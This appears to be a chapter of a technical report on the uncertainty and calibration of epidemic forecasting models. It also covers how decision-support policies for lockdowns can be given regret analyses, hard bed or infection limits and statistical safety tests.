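A simulator can be wrong about the future in three ways. Its parameters may be off, for instance if R is 2.5 instead of 3. Its structure may be wrong, as when an SIR model leaves out the days between catching a disease and passing it on. And the scenario, meaning the outside conditions the modellers assume, may not happen, because a new variant arrives or people stop following the rules.

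More data mainly reduce uncertainty about parameters, and not about all of them. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* that case counts cannot separate the number of people at risk from the share of infections that get reported. A million people at risk, with one infection in ten reported, can produce the same case curve as 200,000 people with one in two reported. But 100,000 doses of vaccine would cover a tenth of those at risk in the first situation and half in the second. Health officials would need other evidence, such as an antibody survey, to tell which situation they were in.

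### What 940 uncertain inputs do to a projection

CovidSim, the Imperial College model behind Report 9, has 940 input parameters. In 2021 a team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of how uncertainty in those inputs affects the model's projections.

The team first tried to reproduce Report 9. The original program gave exactly the published results on the Azure cloud service, but the team could not reproduce them on a Linux machine. They did not look for the cause because Imperial no longer supported that version. This doesn't show that Report 9 was wrong, but developers of a learned policy should publish the computing environment along with the code.

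The team used the newer public version for everything else. Many of the 940 inputs, such as most of the vaccination settings, play no part in these COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team varied 60 inputs in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that mattered most. It let each of these take any value in a plausible range with equal probability, then ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

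Both scenarios combined case isolation and household quarantine with Report 9's rule for switching distancing and school closures on and off. In the stricter scenario, R started at 2.4 and the thresholds were 60 intensive-care cases a week for switching the measures on and 15 for switching them off. In the looser one, R started at 2.6 and the thresholds were 400 and 300.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
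|---|---|---|
| Average spread of the inputs (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of projected deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Share of the variation in deaths due to three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

Any model of a growing epidemic can produce a threefold amplification, so this does not by itself discredit a model. In the running SIR example, infections grow at 0.2 per day and multiply about 400-fold in 30 days. If the growth rate is 10% higher, there are 82% more infections at the end.

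The consequences for a decision-maker are still large. Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was nearly double that, with a small chance of five or six times as many deaths. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs could reach that number in under 200 days.

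The three most influential inputs were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The last two describe measures, which is awkward for a learned policy that has to choose between them. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, argues for assessing uncertainty about the disease and about the interventions together.

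Even these wide ranges did not include the deaths Britain recorded. The simulated epidemics started too slowly in both scenarios, and the team concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Estimating the thresholds from data did not solve the problem. This is not a fair test of Report 9, which was never meant as a forecast. But every run used the same equations, and all 3,000 runs in a scenario shared one starting value of R and one pair of thresholds, so a 95% range from them describes what that simulator does in that scenario. A minister who thinks the range has a 95% chance of containing the real outcome will be far too confident.

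### How often the stated ranges were right

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges a forecaster stated beforehand. If the ranges are well calibrated, 95% of outcomes fall inside the 95% ranges.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has one of the largest records of projections made months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) examined 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, for example combining high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

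The assumptions were often reasonable at first. In 14 of the 19 cases that Howerton and colleagues could check, reality mostly fell between the high and low assumptions. But variants that the scenarios had not included invalidated seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection (the median was 16). The Hub withdrew another round before publication when Omicron appeared. A policy that recommends lockdowns depends on assumptions about restrictions, which Howerton and colleagues could not check because they found no sufficiently detailed data on how well the restrictions worked and how far people complied.

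They then measured coverage in the weeks when the scenarios were closest to what happened:

| Outcome | Coverage of 95% ranges, median single model | Coverage, combined projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

So the typical model's 95% ranges missed more often than not, even when its assumptions were roughly right.

Coverage is easy to game, since a forecast of "between zero and a billion admissions" is never wrong. Forecasters therefore also use the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for epidemics. For one range from l to u, the score is

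interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, or 0.05 for a 95% range. Lower scores are better. Suppose one team forecasts 800 to 1,200 admissions and another 500 to 1,800. If 1,000 people are admitted, the teams score 400 and 1,300, so the narrower forecast wins. If 1,300 are admitted, the first team scores 400 + 40 × 100 = 4,400 and the second still scores 1,300.

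The weighted interval score combines K such ranges with the error of the median forecast m, where y is the outcome:

weighted score = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

The Hub used 11 ranges. As *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the score does not reflect how much harm an error does. Being wrong by 100 beds counts the same whether a region has 1,000 spare beds or none. *When are predictions useful?* proposes a variant of the score that takes context into account.

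### Keeping the disagreement between models

The combined projection did better largely because the Hub's method preserved the disagreement between models. Suppose a hospital has 200 beds, and one model projects a peak of 150 patients while another projects 230, each with a standard deviation of 10. If an analyst averages the two forecasts quantile by quantile (median with median, upper end with upper end), that disagreement is lost. The averaged forecast is centred on 190, a peak to which both models assign very low probability. Its standard deviation is still 10, which implies a 16% chance of running out of beds.

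The Hub averaged the probabilities instead, a method called a linear opinion pool. One model puts the chance of running out of beds near zero and the other puts it near 100%, so the pooled chance is about 50%. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the variance of an equally weighted pool as

pooled variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

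In the example, the variance is 100 + 1,600, so the standard deviation is 41 instead of 10. According to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, averaging quantiles treats the disagreement between models as sampling error and cancels it. This makes sense if the models are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not if one assumes that immunity fades in six months and another that it lasts for years. However, pooling can make ranges too wide when the individual models' ranges were already about right.

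The Hub eventually chose to combine projections by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities and averaging the rest. This combination ranked among the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons with the individual models, but it still missed about one outcome in five. The combined projections did worst during the Delta wave, although the scenarios had covered Delta's transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues, who evaluated the Hub, suggest that this was because vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer.

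Other evidence counts against simple pooling. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) tested forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021. An equally weighted pool of probabilities failed their statistical test in almost three quarters of the states. The official ensemble, which took the median of the models' forecasts at each quantile, failed in about a quarter. A pool that gave more weight to better models did not fail in any state, but Colonna and colleagues appear to have set its weights using the same year's outcomes, which would overstate its performance.

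It is not clear why the equal pool did so badly. Its ranges may have been too wide, but 16 of the 22 individual models also failed, and Colonna and colleagues attribute most of those failures to overconfidence. Developers should choose a pooling method by its coverage on outcomes they did not use to build it. They should check the ranges separately from the central forecasts, because only one of the four models with the best central forecasts was also among the best at quantifying uncertainty.

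### Coverage when cases are rising

Even forecasts for the next few weeks can fail when officials need them most. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams beat a baseline that projected no change in cases. The share of 95% ranges that contained the reported case count fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

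An annual average can hide poor coverage during rapid growth. If coverage is 95% in 40 quiet weeks and 45% in 12 weeks of rapid growth, the average is 83%, which looks tolerable. But most lockdown decisions come up in those 12 weeks. The Scenario Modeling Hub had a similar problem, with its central projection correctly identifying only 24% of increases. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for rising, falling and stable periods.

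Each recommendation should include the uncertainty in the quantity that drives it. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of deaths were generally better than forecasts of cases, probably in part because reported cases give early warning of deaths. A good record of forecasting deaths therefore gives little assurance about a policy that acts on cases.

### From a forecast to a choice

Forecasts this poor can still support a good decision if the same action is best across the whole range. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 16 groups compared four ways of reopening workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people. If workplaces stayed closed for six months, the middle half of the pooled projection ran from 12 to 228 deaths. The 17 models still mostly ranked the options the same way, with staying closed best for health and opening immediately worst.

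A narrow forecast, however, can fail to settle which option is better. If a hospital has 200 beds, a forecast peak of 195 to 205 patients is precise but doesn't show whether the beds will run out. Central estimates can also mislead. In the same county study, staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak led to similar median peaks in hospital demand, but the chance of exceeding 200 beds was 11% with staying closed and 34% with reopening.

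Some apparent disagreement between models arises only because teams define terms differently. The groups in that study first counted "days closed" from different starting dates, and a discussion between two rounds of modelling removed the discrepancy. Developers should check that every team simulated the same action before reporting that models disagree about it.

Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, looked at how early a model can identify the best action. They replayed the 2001 British and 2010 Japanese outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, refitting their simulator each week to the data available by then. After one week of the British outbreak, the simulator projected that ten times as many animals would be culled under vaccination as it did with complete data. Vaccination still ranked first, as it did for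 most of the outbreak.

In the second week, culling only infected farms and their "dangerous contacts" looked about as good as vaccination, so a government could reasonably have chosen it to avoid the cost of vaccinating. With complete data, this option turned out to be very poor. The second-week results had ranked the options correctly but greatly underestimated the gap between them. The assessment with complete data used the same simulator, so the study provides little evidence about errors in the simulator's structure.

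### The chance of being best, and the cost of being wrong

Officials need two figures for each action: the chance that it is the best one, and the regret if it is not. Regret is the extra harm from not having chosen the best action for the future that actually arrives:

regret = harm under the chosen action − harm under the best action in that future

Suppose a government can start a six-week lockdown today or wait, and considers each week of lockdown as bad as 100 deaths. It has three plausible models. In model A people are already being careful, in model B the disease spreads slowly, and in model C a more transmissible variant is taking over.

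| Model | Chance | Harm if it locks down | Harm if it waits | Better action | Regret from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 300 deaths + 6 weeks = 900 | 700 deaths = 700 | Wait | 200 |
| B | 40% | 400 deaths + 6 weeks = 1,000 | 900 deaths = 900 | Wait | 100 |
| C | 20% | 1,000 deaths + 6 weeks = 1,600 | 4,200 deaths + 10 weeks = 5,200 | Lock down | 3,600 |

Waiting has an 80% chance of being best, but its average regret is 720 (20% of 3,600), compared with 120 for locking down (40% of 200 plus 40% of 100). A government that wants to minimise average harm should lock down, but ministers should know before they decide that the lockdown will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

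A vote among the models would favour waiting by two to one, but that result is misleading because voting does not account for the size of the regret. Voting need not mislead in every case, since *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* found that voting rules picked the same interventions as a ranking by average projection in two outbreak examples.

The weak point in this calculation is the 20%, since nobody can measure the chance that a model is right. The developers can instead report the value at which the advice changes. If A and B remain equally likely, locking down has the lower average regret as long as model C has more than a 4% chance of being right. An epidemiologist who can't defend 20% may still be willing to say that the chance is above 4%. With the original chances, the advice also reverses if ministers think a week of lockdown is worse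 than 250 deaths.

*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) tests 78 rules for tightening and relaxing restrictions without assigning probabilities to the models. It runs the rules in 20,000 simulated futures, which combine 100 sets of fitted parameters with 200 sets of assumptions about things past data revealed little about, such as willingness to be vaccinated. It then compares the rules by their 75th-percentile regret, the level that regret does not exceed in three quarters of the futures.

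The choice of percentile is a judgement about risk. In the example, the 75th-percentile regret is zero for waiting and 200 for locking down, so this criterion favours waiting. The largest possible regret is 3,600 for waiting but still 200 for locking down, so judging by that favours locking down. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues say that other percentiles can change their rankings too, but not their main conclusion that most rules with fixed case thresholds did worse than rules that began stricter and relaxed later. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* gives a reason to look beyond the 75th percentile, because its control strategies differed noticeably only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks that spread to several premises.

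The English Q-learning system averages over 25 sets of transmission rates, but this accounts for only part of this uncertainty because all 25 sets use the same model structure.

### What to attach to each recommendation

Every recommendation should come with a one-page report. For the example, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Lock down for six weeks from today |
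| Alternatives considered | Waiting, which the tuned threshold rule recommends. The system cannot assess closing only bars and restaurants |
| Disagreement between models | A and B favour waiting, by 200 and 100. C favours lockdown, by 3,600 |
| What would reverse the advice | A chance of 4% or less for model C, or a week of lockdown worth more than 250 deaths |
| Past coverage | 95% ranges for admissions two weeks ahead contained 47 of 50 outcomes, including 11 of 13 when admissions were rising |
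| Void if | Sequencing rules out the new variant, or available intensive-care beds change by more than 10% |
| Expires | 14 days after the date of the latest data |

The entry on alternatives should include options that the system could not consider, because otherwise a minister may assume that it rejected them.

Developers should measure past coverage using dated forecasts that the system made before the outcomes were known, such as those from its shadow run. They should report counts as well as percentages. Well-calibrated 95% ranges could easily contain only 11 of 13 outcomes by chance, but they would contain nine or fewer only about 0.3% of the time, assuming errors in different weeks are independent.

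Each condition that voids the advice must be something that is measured, with a numerical threshold. "If the situation changes" is too vague to be useful. Austin's loss of intensive-care beds in October 2020 would have triggered a capacity condition immediately. The Hub's evaluation counted a new variant as having arrived when it passed 50% of infections nationally, which works in a retrospective analysis but is too late for a warning. If the ratio of new-variant to old-variant infections grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per day, the new variant takes about 22 days to go from 10% of infections to 50%. A threshold of 10% would give officials those three weeks to reconsider.

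An expiry date on a recommendation covers changes that nobody thought to list. Brouwer and colleagues advise that projections made during exponential growth are generally unreliable beyond two weeks, so advice about a lockdown should last no longer than that while infections are rising. Advice on vaccination order could reasonably last 12 weeks, because unforeseen variants took a median of 16 weeks to overtake the Hub's scenarios. The period should run from the date of the data, not publication. The Hub took an average of five weeks to publish projections after agreeing on scenarios, so some of its rounds would have expired before publication.

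Expiry should trigger a new decision about the lockdown. It should not end the lockdown automatically.

### When the system should decline to advise

Designers have to build in a way for the system to decline, which it should do in any of these cases:

- Its inputs are missing, or lie outside the range covered in its tests.
- One of the conditions that void the advice has already occurred.
- Two weekly outcomes in a row have fallen outside its 95% ranges.
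- The best action depends on a judgement between models that its expert advisers cannot make, for instance if the advice reverses when model C's chance passes 20% and their estimates run from 10% to 30%.

The third rule would rarely stop a well-calibrated system. If errors in different weeks were independent, such a system would trigger the rule by chance in about 12% of years. Real errors tend to cluster in consecutive weeks, so false alarms would be somewhat more common. During the US waves, the coverage of case forecasts fell below 50%. Even at 50% coverage, any two consecutive weeks would have at least a 25% chance of triggering the rule.

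A wide forecast range alone is not a reason to withhold a recommendation. In the reopening study, the projected ranges were extremely wide, but the models' ranking of the options was still useful.

A good objection to all this is that the system would stop making recommendations just when officials most want help. This is more or less what happened with US case forecasts, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting in December 2021, as Omicron was taking off, after repeated periods of poor coverage. In the last set it posted, the outcomes fell outside the 95% ranges in most places, even one week ahead. Withdrawing the forecasts was the right decision, because people who relied on those ranges would have been badly misled.

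When the system declines to make a recommendation, waiting for it to recover is in effect a decision to delay, and infections growing at 0.2 per day quadruple in a week. The system should therefore alert officials the same day, explain why it declined, and list the options with what each model projects for them. It should also show what the tuned threshold rule recommends, unless the problem also affects the rule's inputs.

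The modellers can then work on the cause. After withdrawing its round in December 2021, the Scenario Modeling Hub wrote new scenarios using early data on Omicron from South Africa. The new projections tracked the wave particularly well over three months, and for cases and hospital admissions they outperformed other teams' ensemble forecasts made four weeks ahead.

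## Hard limits on what may be recommended

A government may want to rule out some outcomes altogether, such as intensive care running out of beds. A weighted penalty in the reward cannot do this, because a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it. Designers therefore add hard constraints, which are limits the system must not cross however much reward it would gain. The protection a limit gives depends on how the designers define it.

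### Four ways to write down a bed limit

Suppose a region has 200 intensive-care beds for COVID patients.

| Form of the limit | Instruction to the computer | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtract points for every patient above 200 | Overflow, whenever preventing it would cost more points |
| Average constraint | Keep the average peak at or below 200 | Severe overflow in some epidemics, offset by empty beds in others |
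| Chance constraint | Exceed 200 in at most 5% of epidemics | Overflow of any size in those 5% |
| Limit at all times | Never exceed 200 | No overflow, if the model is right and some permitted measure can always prevent it |

A penalty is the easiest form of limit to program and the weakest, because whether the limit holds depends on the penalty's weight. In *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2020), the best plan with a weight of 100 on hospital overflow holds infections at about the level hospitals can handle. With a weight of 1, infections exceed that level significantly for a short time. Designers can keep raising the weight, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum does not guarantee that the limit holds.

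The standard alternative is a constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward separate from a cost, such as patients above capacity, and asks the computer to

maximise the average total reward

while keeping the average total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. Many learners still use a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight λ during training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d)

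The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. Officials can then set the limit as a number of beds instead of guessing a weight.

A limit on the average peak still allows individual epidemics to exceed it. If nine epidemics in ten peak at 150 patients and the tenth peaks at 500, the average peak is 185. The policy satisfies a limit of 200, yet one epidemic in ten leaves 300 people without a bed. The best policy under an average constraint may even be random, and no minister could defend deciding on a lockdown that way. For example, if strict measures lead to a peak of 150 and loose ones to 500, and the objective favours loose measures, the policy can choose them with a probability of one in seven and still average exactly 200.

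Designers can turn the average into a probability by setting the cost to 1 if the hospitals overflow and 0 if they don't. But the standard version discounts later costs as well as later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95 per day, an overflow on day 60 counts as 0.046, so a policy that is certain to overfill the hospitals on that day satisfies a 5% limit. Anyone who uses this method for an epidemic should leave the cost undiscounted.

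HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning with Safety Constraints* that a learner breaks its limits while it is still learning, which is another reason to train only in a simulator. They prove that, if some policy can meet the limit, the finished policy keeps the average cost within a small margin of it with high probability. By their formula, a problem the size of the English one (200 states, four actions and ten decisions) would need about 400 trillion simulated steps for a margin of 0.04 and 95% confidence, if each step costs at most 1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but a proof of this kind would not have covered the English Q-learner, which trained for 800,000 steps per set of transmission rates.

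A chance constraint, which bounds the probability that a single run breaks the limit, is closer to what officials usually mean. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) argue in *SPoRt* that many practical applications need such a bound, which an average cannot supply. Both Austin studies used chance constraints. Duque and colleagues searched for triggers that let hospitalizations exceed capacity in at most 1% of simulated epidemics, and Yang and colleagues allowed 5% for intensive care.

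A chance constraint limits the probability of overflow but not its size. In the Austin comparison, the French rule ran out of intensive-care beds almost twice as often as the rule that protected the wrong kind of bed. Yet in the worst 5% of epidemics, its overflow was at least 1,273 patient-days, compared with at least 1,476 under the other rule (a patient-day is one patient without a bed for one day). The median overflow was zero for both rules, so reporting only the median would have hidden these overflows. Designers can also limit the conditional value at risk, here the average overflow in the worst 5% of epidemics.

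The limit must also cover a stated period. *Analytic solution of Markovian epidemics without re-infections on heterogeneous networks* (2023) defines the probability of exceeding hospital capacity as the highest probability at any one moment. Suppose one epidemic in ten overfills the hospitals for a week, and that week is equally likely to be any of ten. The probability by this definition is 1%, although the probability that hospitals overfill at some point in the ten weeks is 10%.

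### The smallest cut that keeps infections under a cap

Keeping an epidemic within a limit at all times requires acting before it reaches the limit. One method, a control barrier function, does this by restricting how fast the epidemic may approach the limit. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) derives one for the SIR model.

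Let C be the cap on the infectious fraction I, and let u be the cut in contacts, so that transmission falls from β to β(1 − u). The room left under the cap is h = C − I. The method requires that

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where a is a rate constant that the designers choose. With a at 0.05 per day, infections may use up at most 5% of the remaining room per day. After t days, the room is then at least e^(−at) times what it was at the start, so it can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

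Room shrinks exactly as fast as infections grow, so the SIR equation for dI/dt turns this condition into

β(1 − u)SI − γI ≤ a(C − I)

Solving for u gives the smallest cut that satisfies it:

u = 1 − [a(C − I) + γI] / (βSI)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the running example, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Suppose that 95% of people are susceptible and the cap is 1%. The flows below are per 100,000 people per day.

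| Infectious | New infections without a cut | Recoveries | Permitted rise | Smallest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 57 | 20 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 142.5 | 50 | 25 | 47% |
| 1% (the cap) | 285 | 100 | 0 | 65% |

When 0.2% of the population is infected, the number of infected people rises by 37 a day, within the permitted 40. At 0.5%, new infections may not exceed 75 a day (50 recoveries plus the permitted rise of 25), so contacts must fall by 47%. At the cap, new infections may not exceed recoveries.

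This formula can also act as a filter on a learned policy. If a neural network recommends a 30% cut when 0.5% of people are infectious, the filter raises it to 47%, but it leaves a recommendation of 60% unchanged. The proof then covers the network and filter together, even if nobody can explain the network. Kushwaha and colleagues list such filters among the usual ways to enforce a limit at every step.

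The cut is the smallest that meets the chosen condition at each moment, but it is not necessarily the least burdensome plan over a whole epidemic. A stricter cut earlier might allow a shorter intervention, and the learned policy is meant to find such plans.

Limits on hospital patients or deaths require an extra step, because a cut in contacts changes them only indirectly. Molnár and colleagues apply the condition twice, once to the gap between the current count and the limit and once to the speed at which that gap is shrinking. The proof holds only if the gap isn't shrinking too fast at the start. To enforce limits on both hospital patients and deaths, they calculate the cut that each limit requires and use the larger.

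In a test on a model fitted to US data, the method started on 1 June 2020 and kept infections below a cap of 200,000 while gradually reducing the measures to zero. The United States actually had a second wave that summer. But the fitted model generated the epidemic that the method controlled, and its fitted population was 33 million, about a tenth of the country's.

### When the model is wrong or the figures are late

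Suppose a new variant raises true transmission by 20%, to 0.36. Even with the 65% cut at the cap, infections grow at 0.36 × 0.35 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% a day, and exceed the cap. The proof is still valid, but it applies to an epidemic with transmission of 0.30.

The rule still limits the damage, because it requires a larger cut once infections pass the cap. With the wrong value of β, infections settle at 1.5%. If a is 0.1, they settle at 1.2%, but measures start at 0.35% infectious instead of 0.21%, which leaves less time to organise them. To make the cap hold in both cases, designers have to plan for the higher value, which requires a 71% cut at the cap. *Control of SIR Epidemics* takes this worst-case approach and suggests estimating the possible errors early in the outbreak, before isolation begins, but few data are available then.

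Late figures can be worse than a wrong parameter. Molnár and colleagues estimated that confirmed US cases lagged infections by 11 days. In the example, unchecked infections grow at about 0.185 per day, so they increase more than sevenfold in 11 days. When the reported share of people infectious is 0.2%, the true share is already about 1.5%, but the formula requires no cut.

To correct for the delay, they run the model forward from the 11-day-old figures to today. The original proof still holds if the model is exact. Otherwise, they prove a weaker statement, in which the cap rises with the prediction error. In the running example, errors that leave the cut up to five percentage points too small would raise the guaranteed cap from 1% to 1.4%.

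Prediction errors can easily be larger than that. Suppose the figures from 11 days ago show 0.05% of the population infectious and true transmission is again 20% higher than assumed. The model predicts 0.38% today, so the formula requires a 37% cut. But 0.72% are actually infectious, and the right cut is 65%. Molnár and colleagues did not test such a case, because their simulations assumed no error in the delay or the parameters.

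*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, Butler and Paré, 2026) extends the method to several places that infect each other. It adds a safety margin to the condition. The margin is either constant or, because small outbreaks are hard to measure, larger when infections are low. The proof assumes that errors never exceed a known bound and that every place has strong enough measures available.

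The test covers three places, with caps of 45%, 35% and 40% of people infected. Under random noise, the plain method sometimes exceeded the caps, while both robust versions stayed below them. The version with the larger margin at low infection levels needed 47% more total effort.

But the proof does not cover this test, because it requires an upper bound on the noise and the simulated noise has none. The paper also gives a formula for how much control is certain to be enough. For the third location, that is about 0.57 without noise and 0.95 with the safety margin, but the simulation allowed only 0.41. The cap can still hold with less control, as it did here, but this guarantee has only been tested, not proved. The caps are also far above what hospitals could cope with. If only one infected person in 1,000 needed intensive care, 35% infected would fill 35 beds per 100,000 people. *Modeling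 robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation* (Runge, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chicago had about 22 per 100,000 for COVID patients in 2020. Samadi and colleagues leave reporting delays to future work.

Runge and colleagues modeled COVID measures in Chicago that began either one or seven days after intensive-care occupancy crossed a trigger. The longer delay raised the probability of running out of beds by 10–60%, and stronger measures could not make up for it. To keep beds from running out, measures had to start when COVID patients filled no more than 60% of the beds available to them, or 40% if transmission had risen more sharply.

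One of Illinois's triggers was met when fewer than 20% of all intensive-care beds were free. Other patients filled 44% of Chicago's beds on average, so COVID patients would fill about 64% of the remaining beds before the trigger was met. That is slightly too late in the milder of the two scenarios and much too late in the other. A hard limit on beds therefore requires a trigger that is met before the limit is reached, and designers should have to show how they calculated the gap between the two.

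### When people will not cut their contacts enough

The formula gives the cut that people must actually make, which may be smaller than the one a government orders. Suppose people in the running example will reduce their contacts by at most half. At the cap, infections then grow by about 4% a day, and recommending a 65% cut can't prevent that.

*Infinite horizon optimal control of a SIR epidemic under an ICU constraint* (2023) proves which states still allow infections to be kept under a cap when measures have a maximum strength. By its formula, a 50% cut in transmission that starts when 0.2% of people are infectious and 95% are susceptible leads to a peak of 4.9% infectious, so a 5% cap is achievable from there but a 1% cap is not. Designers should have to make this calculation before they promise any cap, using the largest cut that people have sustained in practice. Even Austin's strictest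 stage could not have stopped infections from growing until some residents were immune.

The largest achievable cut may also shrink over time. *Optimal Control of a Reaction-Diffusion Epidemic Model with Noncompliance* (2024) models refusal as spreading much like the disease, with compliant people sometimes giving up after contact with non-compliant ones. If real behaviour is similar, the achievable cut could be much smaller in week ten of a lockdown than in week one, and a proof that assumes a constant maximum would stop holding without warning.

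Voluntary caution, by contrast, makes a hard limit easier to keep. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) proves that a cap on infections holds without any intervention if people become careful enough as infections rise. In the running example, they would have to voluntarily cut their contacts by about two thirds when 1% are infectious. If they cut them by half, the government needs to remove only 30% of the remaining contacts. But voluntary caution should count towards meeting a hard limit only if recent data confirm it, because it can fade.

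Neighbouring regions may not cooperate either. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (2024) calculates how much non-compliance by its neighbours a member of a network can withstand. Suppose a region at the 1% cap can cut contacts by 80%. It then has 57 new local infections and 100 recoveries per 100,000 people each day, so it can absorb up to 43 infections a day from outside. If its neighbours cause more, the region will break its cap even if its own residents follow every rule.

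### What 300 clean runs support

Most simulators are too complicated for a proof like the one above, but designers can still run the policy in many simulated epidemics and count the breaches. If the true probability of a breach were 1%, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs would be 0.99^N. This falls below 5% at 299 runs, so 299 runs without a breach give 95% confidence that the true probability is below 1%. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate use the general form, in which N runs without a breach give a confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the risk is at most ε. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut that medical researchers use, an upper limit of 3/n on the risk after no events in n patients.

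A few breaches need not disqualify a policy, but they require more runs:

| Breaches observed | Runs needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

When Duque and colleagues re-optimised their triggers assuming weaker protection of high-risk residents, demand exceeded hospital capacity in 0.7% of simulated epidemics, or two in 300. With 95% confidence, that result supports a claim that the true rate is under about 2.1%, but not that it is under 1%. Even the 2.1% bound is valid only if the 300 epidemics were not used in the search for the triggers. Yang and colleagues tested their later rule on new epidemics of this kind.

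*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns the calculation into an acceptance test for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. Its experiments used simulated control tasks, not epidemics, but three features of the test carry over well to epidemic policy.

Their test counts a run as a failure if the policy either breaks a safety limit or fails at its task. Both conditions are needed because a policy can avoid one kind of failure by accepting the other. For example, permanent lockdown would never overfill a hospital, so an epidemic version of the test should also count a run as a failure if restrictions exceed an agreed number of days.

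These bounds also require independent runs, a condition epidemic modellers can easily violate by mistake. Suppose a designer runs 300 simulations, using each of 25 sets of transmission rates 12 times. If the rates largely decide whether hospitals overflow, there are in effect only 25 independent runs. If hospitals don't overflow in any of them, the results support a claim that the probability of overflow is under 11%, not under 1%. Each run therefore needs freshly drawn parameters as well as fresh random events.

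Finally, GS and colleagues repeat the test with different amounts of error in the policy's observations and actions to find the conditions in which the policy is reliable. For an epidemic, designers could test all 27 combinations of three reporting delays, three levels of compliance and three values of R. If a policy passed with five-day delays but failed with ten-day ones, officials would know to stop relying on it when laboratories fall that far behind.

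Testing many policies also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. Suppose 100 candidates each overfill hospitals in 2% of epidemics. Any one of them has only a 0.2% chance of 300 clean runs, meaning runs in which hospitals never overfill, but there is a 21% chance that at least one of the 100 will have them. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) uses a standard correction that requires more confidence from each test. With 100 candidates, each would need 754 clean runs instead of 299. Alternatively, the designers can choose one policy first and then test it once on new epidemics.

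Changing a policy after it has been tested quickly weakens the guarantee. Cloete and colleagues prove that if a new policy is never more than α times as likely as the old one to take any action, its risk over T decisions is at most α^T times the old limit. If α is 1.1, a 1% limit becomes 2.6% over ten decisions and 17% over 30. The true risk may be much lower, but a system that retrains every week should repeat the test each time, since 299 runs of a fast simulator take little computing time.

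Counting how often a disaster occurs across simulation runs becomes impractical when the disaster is very rare. *Analytic solution of Markovian epidemics* estimates that measuring a one-in-a-million probability accurately takes at least ten million runs. It offers an exact formula instead, but the formula has 3^N terms for N people, or about 3.5 billion for 20 people.

All these numbers apply only to the simulator that produced the runs, so the policy must also pass in simulators built by other teams. Even those simulators may still differ from the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on the difference between a simulator and the real system across all states, but a tighter bound requires samples from more closely spaced states. Engineers can collect these samples from a robot by putting it into thousands of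 positions, but governments have no equivalent way to collect them for epidemics.

### Limits on the measures themselves

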